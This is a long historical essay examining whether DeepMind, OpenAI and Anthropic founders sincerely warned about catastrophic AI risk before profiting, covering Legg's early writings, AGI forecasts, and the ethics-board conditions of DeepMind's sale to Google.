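# What the founders of AI labs wrote and did about catastrophic AI risk before their companies made money

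## The dispute over motives and the dates that matter

Several founders of the largest AI companies have warned that AI could kill people on a vast scale. They include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their warnings reached a wide public in 2023, when their companies were selling AI products or hurrying to do so, and a dispute began over whether the founders meant what they said. Much of that dispute is about what they had said before AI could make them rich, and when that period ended.

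The dispute also involves three ideas that newspapers often confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do, a definition close to the wording in TIME's profile of Legg. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the phrase, in 1997; Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and spread it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in all areas, which Altman called "superhuman machine intelligence" in his 2015 posts. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. The term does not cover job losses or fake news, however serious, though both took up much of the public debate in 2023.

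### The quarrel of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), when a senator asked for concrete proposals, he called for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw the licence, safety tests that a system must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. He wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source developers (those who publish their models for anyone to run), and he justified licensing more by the power of a future AGI than by that of existing models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis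 and Amodei among the signers and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers.

Critics saw self-interest in this. Brian Merchant, a columnist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), had already written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* that Andreessen, an investor, thought large companies wanted rules too expensive for anyone else to follow. He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while devout Baptists campaigned for it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar charge on behalf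 of open-source developers, and according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took his side. In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". These critics had interests of their own, as Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, LeCun's employer, which was giving its models away.

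Defenders of the executives reply that the founders said much the same things years earlier, when they had little to sell. At the Senate hearing, the chairman even read Altman a line from his own 2015 blog post. If the defenders have their dates right, the warnings of 2023 cannot have been purely a tactic adopted that year.

Even a founder without revenue needs investors and recruits, and a warning about an immensely powerful technology may attract both. Andreessen's comparison sorts people into believers and profiteers, but one person can be both. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng writes that he has seen people begin with mild warnings, win attention or praise for them, and grow more alarmist over time, partly because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. On this account, an early warning may be the first step toward the alarmism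 that critics complain of. Ng also concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, a caution that applies to his own side as well.

### The founders

Legg worked as a software engineer before he began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. His thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had turned to neuroscience. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a progressive activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. Hassabis became chief executive and Legg chief scientist. Suleyman led the work on applications and later became head of Microsoft AI.

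Altman sold his start-up and then became president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. In 2015 he founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had earlier invested in DeepMind. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Sutskever, already one of the best-known researchers on neural networks, left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and is OpenAI's president.

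Amodei trained as a physicist and in 2014 joined the Californian laboratory of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He worked there under Andrew Ng, who later accused the industry of spreading fear. He moved to Google and then to OpenAI, where he rose to lead research. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues.

### When there was something to gain

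A commercial stake here means any money, equity, funding, recruits or control that a person could gain or lose through AI when they made a statement. By this definition, "before commercial success" has no single date, because the founders acquired their stakes at different times and some acquired several kinds.

| Date | Person | Event | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Legg, Hassabis, Suleyman | They found DeepMind in London | Founders' shares in a company without a product |
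| 2010–2013 | Legg, Hassabis, Suleyman | Outside investors buy in, among them Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Musk | Shares that now have a price; a need for more money |
| January 2014 | Legg, Hassabis, Suleyman | Google buys DeepMind | Proceeds of the sale; jobs and a research budget at Google |
| 2014–2019 | Altman | President of Y Combinator | Interests in many start-ups; standing among investors |
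| 2014–2016 | Amodei | Researcher at Baidu, then at Google | Salary and scientific reputation |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Brockman | They announce OpenAI as a nonprofit | No shares; donations, recruits and control of the laboratory |
| 2016–2020 | Amodei | Researcher and later research chief at OpenAI | Salary and influence; from 2019 the possibility of equity |
| 2019 | Altman, Sutskever, Brockman | OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company; Microsoft invests | Equity for staff; outside investors who expect a return |
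| 2020 | Altman, Sutskever, Brockman | OpenAI launches its first paid product, access to the language model GPT-3 | Revenue from customers |
| 2021 | Amodei | He co-founds Anthropic | Founder's shares; a need for investors |
| November 2022 | Altman, Sutskever, Brockman | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Revenue on a much larger scale within months |

A capped-profit company limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in and passes anything beyond that to the nonprofit.

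The answers in the table differ quite a lot from person to person. DeepMind was an ordinary business from the start, and its *Annual Return* (2012) to the British companies register gives its type as a private company limited by shares. Legg's writing before 2010 predates any company of his own, but when he and Hassabis spoke between 2010 and the sale, they were founders who held shares and needed investors. Altman had no AI laboratory when he published his posts in early 2015, but he ran a firm that made its money by picking start-ups. By then Hassabis had sold his company and Amodei was an employee at Baidu, so each of the three would have had different things to lose and to gain by giving a warning that spring.

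The end of 2019 is a convenient cutoff for the early record, meaning the founders' statements, papers, contracts and private messages on AI risk. At that point OpenAI had no paid product, Anthropic did not exist, and DeepMind worked mainly for its owner. But the cutoff marks only the absence of large sales to customers. DeepMind's founders had long since taken Google's money, and OpenAI had taken Microsoft's.

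OpenAI is the hardest case because a nonprofit has no shares to give its founders, yet some of them became very rich. The evidence comes largely from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company in the spring of 2026. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own (Newsday, 2026). The value of that stake in 2026 is weak evidence of what he expected in 2015, when the organisation relied mainly on Musk's donations. Musk put his contribution at roughly $38 million, far below the $1 billion he had pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

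Altman's financial interest in OpenAI is less clear than he made it sound in 2023, when he told the senators that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". In court three years later, Bloomberg reported, he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He also testified that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and had handed early employees equity interests worth a multiple of that sum. He was defending himself against Musk, but if his testimony is correct, he gave money away while he was gaining control of the laboratory.

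### Four questions for an early document

Dates rule out some motives but don't establish which of the remaining ones a founder had. Four questions can help judge motives further, and they apply to blog posts as well as contracts.

How strongly a warning shows what its author believed depends partly on what the author could gain from it at the time. Suppose a university chemist writes that a new pesticide will poison rivers. She sells nothing, so she gains a little attention at most. Two years later she opens a company that tests river water and prints the same sentence in its brochure. Her belief may not have changed, but the sentence is now weaker evidence of it, because she would have reason to print it either way. In his letter Ng lists what a warning about AI can bring: investors who reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, publicity, the chance to pose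 as the safe alternative to a dangerous rival, and regulations that burden competitors. Such regulations require a government that is ready to legislate, but a founder with no product or customers can gain the other benefits. The absence of revenue in 2010 or 2015 therefore does not by itself show that a founder had nothing to gain from a warning.

One way to judge a warning about AI risk is to ask whether its author gave up money, speed or control for the sake of safety. Signing the extinction statement of May 2023 required no such sacrifice, since the Center for AI Safety asked signers only for confirmation by email or in person. People who sacrifice nothing can still be sincere, and a sacrifice can have a second purpose, such as winning over nervous customers. But a sacrifice does rule out the simplest cynical explanation, that the speaker wanted only the benefit of sounding careful.

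Founders' private papers can support or undermine their public statements about AI risk. Private worry about the danger supports those statements, while a private plan to use them for commercial gain undermines them. The papers need careful reading, because people write emails to persuade someone, often a donor or a recruit, and because lawyers choose which ones the public sees. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers put to Brockman in court a 2017 journal entry that reads "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is good evidence that Brockman thought about becoming a billionaire, but it doesn't show whether he also feared AI.

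Founders' later conduct is better evidence of how strong their concern about catastrophic risk was than of whether they had it at the beginning. A promise of caution is easy to keep until keeping it would hurt the business, and founders who break it then may still have meant it when they made it. Fortune (2025) contrasts Altman's call for a licensing agency in 2023 with his testimony of May 2025, when he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He may never have wanted the agency, he may have learned something in between that made it seem unnecessary, or he may have wanted it until his company had more to lose.

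## Legg and Hassabis on AI risk before the sale to Google, 2008 to 2013

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), the earliest long document in the record, dates from June 2008, two years before DeepMind existed. Legg was finishing a doctorate on a Swiss research grant, and he wanted to show that scientists can study superintelligent machines mathematically even though nobody knows how to build one. He called the title "deliberately provocative". Most AI researchers at the time left the subject to science fiction, and he described it as almost taboo among them.

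### The thesis

Legg first needed a definition of intelligence that would fit machines as well as people. He had worked one out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected well-known informal definitions of human intelligence and extracted their essential features, which amount to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, in their terms, is anything that acts, and an environment is anything a computer could simulate that answers the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. A maze is an environment, and so is a game of chess. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in all of them:

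Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. If one environment takes a program of 10 bits and another takes 20 (real ones would need more), success in the first counts 1,024 times as much. A program that only plays chess, however well, therefore scores badly, while a learner that can solve many simple puzzles scores well. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and Legg wrote that turning it into a practical test would need further work.

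The definition covers only how well an agent obtains its reward, not whether the reward is for anything good, so a machine with an enormous score could be very beneficial or disastrous.

In his last chapter Legg argued that such machines are possible. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a wire on a microchip carries signals at 300 million metres per second and switches four billion times a second. A machine can also be far larger than a skull. He then described ways somebody might build one, including scaled-down versions of a mathematically ideal agent that Hutter had devised, simulations of the brain, and artificial evolution. He claimed only that "it is not obvious that they will all fail", but he thought the consequences would be so large that even a small probability justified preparing for them.

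Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, discusses danger in less than three pages at the end. Legg quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion": a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. Legg wrote that humans dominate the earth through intelligence rather than size or strength, and that it is hard to imagine what would follow if something surpassed them in intelligence. The result might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wanted people to start work at once, because moral debate moves slowly and a society that waits until the machines are nearly ready will have no time for it. The thesis does not describe the nightmare, estimate its likelihood or mention extinction, which Legg did only in later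 writing and remarks.

Legg had no company to promote with his warning, but it could please the people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit now known as MIRI. He called the institute perhaps the "premier organisation" for the safe development of powerful AI, and he listed the speakers at its 2007 conference to show that serious people had begun to take an interest. One of them was Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind three years later. After finishing his doctorate, Legg won the Canadian Singularity Institute's $10,000 prize (Wood, 2009, *Machine super intelligence*). He had written his praise before he received the money, but the prize is still an early example of what Ng describes, a reward for talking about superintelligence, and it came from people who wanted to hear more about it.

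### Forecasts and a Halloween lecture

Legg also reviewed his prediction for AGI on his blog at the end of each year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the expected value, which was later because he also gave some weight to the 2030s (Legg, 2009). He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He reasoned that the speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, which would leave algorithms, not computing power, as the obstacle. Neuroscientists had told him that they already understood fairly well how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods would be powerful enough to do its job in an artificial system.

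Readers challenged Legg in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Carl Shulman thought 90% was far too confident and pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the brain, disagreed strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." The reply is a small piece of evidence that he saw his own forecast as bad news, since someone promoting AGI as a product would have little reason to hope for its delay, and in a comment thread he had only a few enthusiasts to impress.

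Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. But in the 2009 post he wrote that his prediction for the past ten years had been 2025, and he presented 2028 as the result of a fresh calculation. He correctly remembered how long ago he made the forecast but was slightly off about the year he had predicted. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he still gives the same odds for the same year, though for a "minimal" AGI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

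On 31 October 2009, Legg lectured on superintelligence at Birkbeck College in London, hosted by UKH+, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. The last item in his outline was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. David Wood, who chaired the meeting and counted an audience of 50, described Legg's answer two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). On his last slide, which he called the "Halloween Scenario", Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations per second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would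 get time on the largest supercomputers. The slide ended with the problem that nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's term for AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

The nightmare scenario in Legg's thesis now had a date and a sequence of events. Wood added that superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results, but that may be his own interpretation of the slide.

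Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), traces the bond between the two founders to a lecture on AI risk in 2009. This may have been the Halloween lecture or another talk that Legg mentioned in December. He had given that one recently at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience institute of University College London where he worked, and its subject was the singularity, the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence. Neither Wood's report nor Legg's post mentions Hassabis, so Mallaby may also mean a third lecture. His story is a recollection published 17 years after the event, but the documents of 2009 make it plausible. Hassabis must have known about Legg's worry by the time they founded DeepMind in 2010, because Legg had already published it in a thesis and on a blog and had presented it to an audience of strangers.

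In another 2009 blog post, on how to fund safe AGI, Legg gave a reason why someone with these fears might still want to build it. He thought the Singularity Institute regarded AGI as so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. Legg thought that relying on one project was almost certain to fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team came close to AGI, when the effort would turn to making its design safe. DeepMind was one company rather than a fund, but this order of work suited it well, as it would any entrepreneur, because it postpones most of the cost of safety until the product nearly works.

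### The 2011 interview

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered eight questions for LessWrong, a blogging site where many readers already worried about superintelligence. The interviewer was emailing experts to learn how seriously academics took the risks of AI. He introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and mentioned the thesis and the prize but not DeepMind. Readers of the introduction would not have learned that Legg now had a financial interest in AI, and the interview did little to promote the company.

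The interviewer first asked Legg by what years he thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His 90% range in 2009 had ended in 2036, so he had begun to allow for a much slower arrival. He nevertheless wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his prediction unchanged.

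The second question asked for the probability of human extinction, or of human suffering, as a result of "badly done AI". Legg's answer is now the best-known passage of the interview, and people often quote only the sentence in which he says that human extinction will probably occur eventually and that technology will likely play a part. *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (Bosker, 2014) used that sentence when it brought the interview to a wider public after the sale to Google. Legg also distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He put the probability of the first at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. This claim is much more alarming than the one about eventual extinction, but it assumes that the AI is badly built, so it is not his overall probability of doom. He thought prolonged suffering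 unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently".

Legg was next asked whether a human-level AGI could make itself vastly more intelligent within hours, days or a few years. His answer was less dramatic than Good's. He expected the team that understood the machine to scale it up to something significantly superhuman first, and thought it would probably improve itself only after that. This self-improvement might be very fast, or it might be impossible because even the best algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power.

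On the fourth question, whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build AGI, Legg saw a "chicken and egg issue". He argued that nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so nobody could say how to make one safe. He thought theorists could usefully settle some points in advance, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that researchers could explore a class of designs on paper and verify that it was safe before anyone built one. They disagreed about whether theory could get far enough without working systems. Legg had a professional interest in the question, because his company existed to build such systems and a rule that safety must come first would have stopped it. However, he had made much the same argument in 2009, before the company existed.

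When next asked how much more the world needed to spend on reducing the risk, Legg said "much more" but did not suggest that any of the money should go to him. He thought extra money alone would probably not help much and could even make things worse. He said the larger obstacle was cultural, since the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

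Asked how AI compared with other threats to human existence, Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought awareness of the danger from AI was too low but feared the consequences of raising it. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. This view gave him a reason to keep his warnings out of newspapers. They appeared on a specialist site, and the general press paid them little attention until 2014.

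Finally, the interviewer asked Legg for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived, and apply what it learned in one game to others. His own company was working toward this milestone, and by the end of 2013 DeepMind had trained a program to play several Atari video games from the images on the screen.

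### What Hassabis left behind

Hassabis left a much smaller record than Legg. His writing from before DeepMind is mainly neuroscience, and his well-known public remarks on safety date from 2014 and later, when he already worked for Google. The evidence for the years in between comes largely from other people's recollections.

Hassabis's one prominent appearance was in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that grew out of the Singularity Institute's circle and was funded by Thiel. He talked about approaches to building AGI. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, this was the first public mention of the company's name. The article drew on 25 people, most of them anonymous, after Hassabis had refused several interview requests. It reported that he had spent a year trying to get invited and that the lecture was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. Even if he went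 to find an investor, he may still have agreed with the others there, who took superintelligence seriously.

*Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby's biography on Hassabis's position. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AI would be safest as a "singleton", here meaning one project so far ahead that no rival can hurry it. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. There is a real argument for safety in this idea, since a laboratory without competitors can go slowly. It also required one laboratory to lead the world, and Hassabis was running a candidate. Because his plan for avoiding catastrophe also served his ambition for DeepMind, it is very hard to tell from his conduct in these years which moved him more.

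The best-known story about Hassabis and AI risk involves Musk, who invested in DeepMind, and comes from accounts given years later. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge if AI turned against it, and Hassabis replied that the AI could follow people there. The story suggests that Hassabis was willing to discuss a hostile superintelligence with an investor without playing down the danger. But it became famous only after the two men had fallen out and Musk had helped to found a rival laboratory, when a story about who had seen the danger first was useful to Musk.

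### Investors and recruits

Talk of superintelligence helped DeepMind with investors, though the warnings may have mattered less than the belief that AGI was possible. Thiel is the clearest case. He had told the Singularity Summit of 2009 that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear for the future, and the magazine *1843* describes him as a more fervent believer in AGI than Hassabis himself. Such an investor needed persuading that someone could build AGI, and warnings about extinction would have added little. Most scientists thought the idea of AGI foolish, and *Book review* reports that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because doing so went against prevailing opinion. By late 2012, it reports, he declined to invest more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream.

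Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the other of DeepMind's two best-known early investors. Unlike Thiel, he was worried about the danger itself, and he also gave money to AI safety research. A founder who had ranked AI as the century's greatest threat would have appealed to him more than one who had never thought about the risk. So Ng's suspicion that warnings draw investment fits Tallinn better than Thiel.

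Legg wrote under his 2009 forecast that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks. DeepMind had to hire from the same scientific community. Legg told TIME that in job interviews he would raise how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, in order to "see how they react to it", and that many candidates found the idea "completely bonkers". DeepMind was a young company competing for scarce researchers and had nothing to gain by scaring them off, so these conversations are better evidence that Legg believed what he said than his LessWrong interview, where the audience already agreed with him.

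But Legg also told TIME that he used the test because he wanted people who could think comfortably beyond the existing state of the art. The test selected for belief in AGI at least as much as for worry about it, and a company with DeepMind's goal would want such believers anyway. His account is also a recollection from 2023. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, supported part of it when she told the magazine that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. No records like the emails and journals from the OpenAI trial are public for DeepMind's first years, so these conversations are the closest thing to private evidence about Legg.

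Legg's later career is consistent with the early documents. According to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, by 2017 he was leading DeepMind's safety work, including research on a "big red button" for stopping a machine that misbehaves, and he gave far fewer talks and interviews than his co-founders. His low profile suggests that publicity was not his main reason for raising the danger. In 2023 he was still leading work on the safety of AGI. He had become more hopeful by then, and put the chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028 at 70%.

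Neither man is known to have done anything between 2010 and 2012 that required DeepMind to give up money, speed or control for safety. They were short of all three. Raising funds took up time that Hassabis wanted for science, and Thiel had stopped investing. When Google offered to buy the company, the founders had bargaining power and used it to ask for an ethics and safety board.

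## DeepMind's conditions for selling to Google, 2013 to 2014

DeepMind's founders required Google to accept limits on what it could do with their technology before they would sell it the company. Because Google had to agree to these limits and a rival bidder refused them, they are the strongest evidence in the early record that founders acted on their concerns about AI risk.

### Why Hassabis sold

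ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the text of a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, traces the decision to an auction at Lake Tahoe in late 2012, where Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students offered their services to the highest bidder. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction he decided he had to sell. By his own earlier reasoning, the sale made DeepMind less safe, so any conditions he obtained had to make up for the lost independence.

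Accounts differ on how much pressure Hassabis was under to sell. According to the magazine *1843*, he did not need to, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Mallaby said at the launch of his biography, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, that Thiel's partners had stopped investing because they saw no product, and that Hassabis then looked to a bidding war for money. The conditions look braver if DeepMind was running out of money, because Hassabis could not then have walked away from a buyer who rejected them without risking the company.

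### The bidding

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, wanted to buy DeepMind after he saw its program play Atari games. Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012, according to ABS News Service, but Mallaby's biography dates Page's approach to June 2013. Both dates can be right if the companies were only showing interest in 2012. *Book review* says Musk may have helped prompt Google's interest by bragging to Page about his own investment in DeepMind.

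The serious talks took place in autumn 2013. According to Mallaby, the founders asked about research budgets and safety before they would discuss a price. People who cared more about the work than the money would do this, but a shrewd seller would too, because a buyer who has already promised budgets and safeguards has shown how much he wants the company.

Meanwhile Hassabis went to dinner at the Californian home of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Mallaby told his audience in New York that Hassabis wanted a second bidder to hurry Google and keep it from pulling out. Zuckerberg promised to make AI central at Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, found Zuckerberg just as excited about both, and concluded that he didn't grasp how much more AI mattered. Facebook still made an offer that would have paid the founders more than Google's, but it dismissed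 their questions about governance, and Zuckerberg would not agree to their conditions. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Mallaby said Hassabis turned him down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time.

Google based its valuation on a price per scientist, and DeepMind countered with about twice as much. Re/code, a technology news site, reported that Page had led the deal himself and that it was largely an acquisition of talent, which fits Google's valuation method. The two sides agreed in January 2014, and Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January.

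Google did not disclose the price, and the reported figures run from $400 million to more than $650 million. Re/code reported the lowest figure, which *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the same day. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), published in The Information, reported more than $500 million. Later reports gave higher figures, with $600 million in 1843 magazine and $650 million in the Times investigation. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* and Mallaby both give the price as £400 million, which Mallaby converts to $658 million. Re/code's sources may therefore have given the amount in pounds as if it were dollars.

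### What Google agreed to

The founders obtained three main conditions. Google was not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, an ethics and safety board was to oversee any AGI that DeepMind built, and DeepMind was to stay in London.

According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the military pledge also covered weapons and has since lapsed. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported that Google had also deleted the ban on military use from its own AI principles. Tallinn, a DeepMind investor, explained to The Guardian in 2017 why control over AI should not simply go to the highest bidder. One of his great concerns was an arms race in autonomous weapons, with AI "literally killing people". A ban on military use addresses one way AI could cause mass deaths, but not the risk of a machine escaping its makers' control.

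The condition that DeepMind stay in London had much less to do with danger. Hassabis had always insisted on it, and it had practical advantages. DeepMind recruited many of its researchers in Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention. DeepMind was also to operate as a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computers, and its separateness and distance from Google made it harder to absorb.

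The condition that bore directly on catastrophic risk was an ethics and safety board. According to the Times investigation, the founders demanded an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee AGI. Tallinn called it "neutral". 1843 magazine reported in 2019 that the arrangement rested on a previously unreported contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drew up and both sides signed in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. It also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

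If DeepMind had built an AGI after an ordinary acquisition, Google, as the sole shareholder, could have ordered it into its own products at once. Under the agreement as the magazine described it, Google would have needed the Ethics Board's consent. That requirement didn't cover technology that fell short of AGI, and DeepMind later supplied Google with algorithms for cooling its data centres. The definition of AGI was therefore very important, since a company that wanted to keep using a profitable system would have had reason to argue that it wasn't AGI. The article doesn't report how the contract defined AGI, who would decide that DeepMind had reached it, or what would happen if Google ignored the board.

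The evidence for the contract is also thin. One anonymous person familiar with the transaction told the magazine that the contract gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology. A second anonymous source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". The company did not deny that the contract existed, but the description of its terms comes from someone who may have wanted to make DeepMind's independence look secure when people were starting to doubt it.

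### The leak

The public learned of the board on the evening of 26 January, when Efrati, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Google had agreed to set it up to prevent abuse of the technology. The Guardian noted three years later that the companies had not confirmed the board when they announced the acquisition.

Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that the ethics board was a condition of the deal, asked what that meant, and answered "No idea". The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* treated the purchase as the latest of several robotics acquisitions and asked whether a robot revolution was coming. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes a follow-up story in which the ethicist Patrick Lin said that such a board "should merely raise the potential issues" that software designers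 might overlook. He was imagining an advisory panel, which would be much weaker than a body with legal control over AGI. A machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the board seemed self-aggrandising and that the field was far from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

The founders made their demand in private talks, and some of their peers mocked it when the news came out, so Ng's suspicion that warnings are a bid for attention fits them badly here. Nobody knows who leaked the story or why, so one of the parties may have wanted it published. But neither company tried to exploit the story, and for years DeepMind would not say who sat on the board.

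A private demand can still raise a price, because a seller who insists on special arrangements for AGI is telling the buyer that he expects to build it. Page was already inclined to believe that. Hassabis even told him that DeepMind might be the most important acquisition Google had ever made, a bold claim about a company with no product when Google already owned Android and YouTube. The founders may have been sincere about safety and still benefited from this effect.

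### What the conditions cost the founders

The best evidence that the founders were sincere is that they turned down more money. Tallinn told the Guardian that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms and that the founders chose it partly because of the promised board, but he added that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations". The Times investigation also reported that Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout, and Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) described Facebook's bid as higher. None of the three accounts gives the size of the difference, so they don't show how much the founders gave up.

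The founders still did well out of the sale. 1843 magazine put Hassabis's stock at probably around £100 million, and Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return. With that much money coming either way, taking the lower offer reduced Hassabis's comfort by less than the difference between the offers suggests. The founders also bargained hard, countering with about twice Google's valuation, and Suleyman has since said that he bluffed about his backers during the talks. The bluff shows that the founders were willing to mislead Google about the strength of their position, so what they told Google in the talks is poor evidence of what they believed, though their worry about safety may still have been sincere.

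Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that he and his colleagues knew they were "sort of underselling" when they sold DeepMind to Google. He said that what mattered to him was the mission, and that Google's enormous computing power would speed up progress towards AGI. He did not mention safety as a reason for choosing Google in that answer. The interview was short, and Hassabis, who by then led Google's AI work, had no reason to dwell on promises that Google had since dropped. Still, by his own account he gave up money mainly for faster progress, which anyone who thinks AGI might be catastrophic would consider a drawback.

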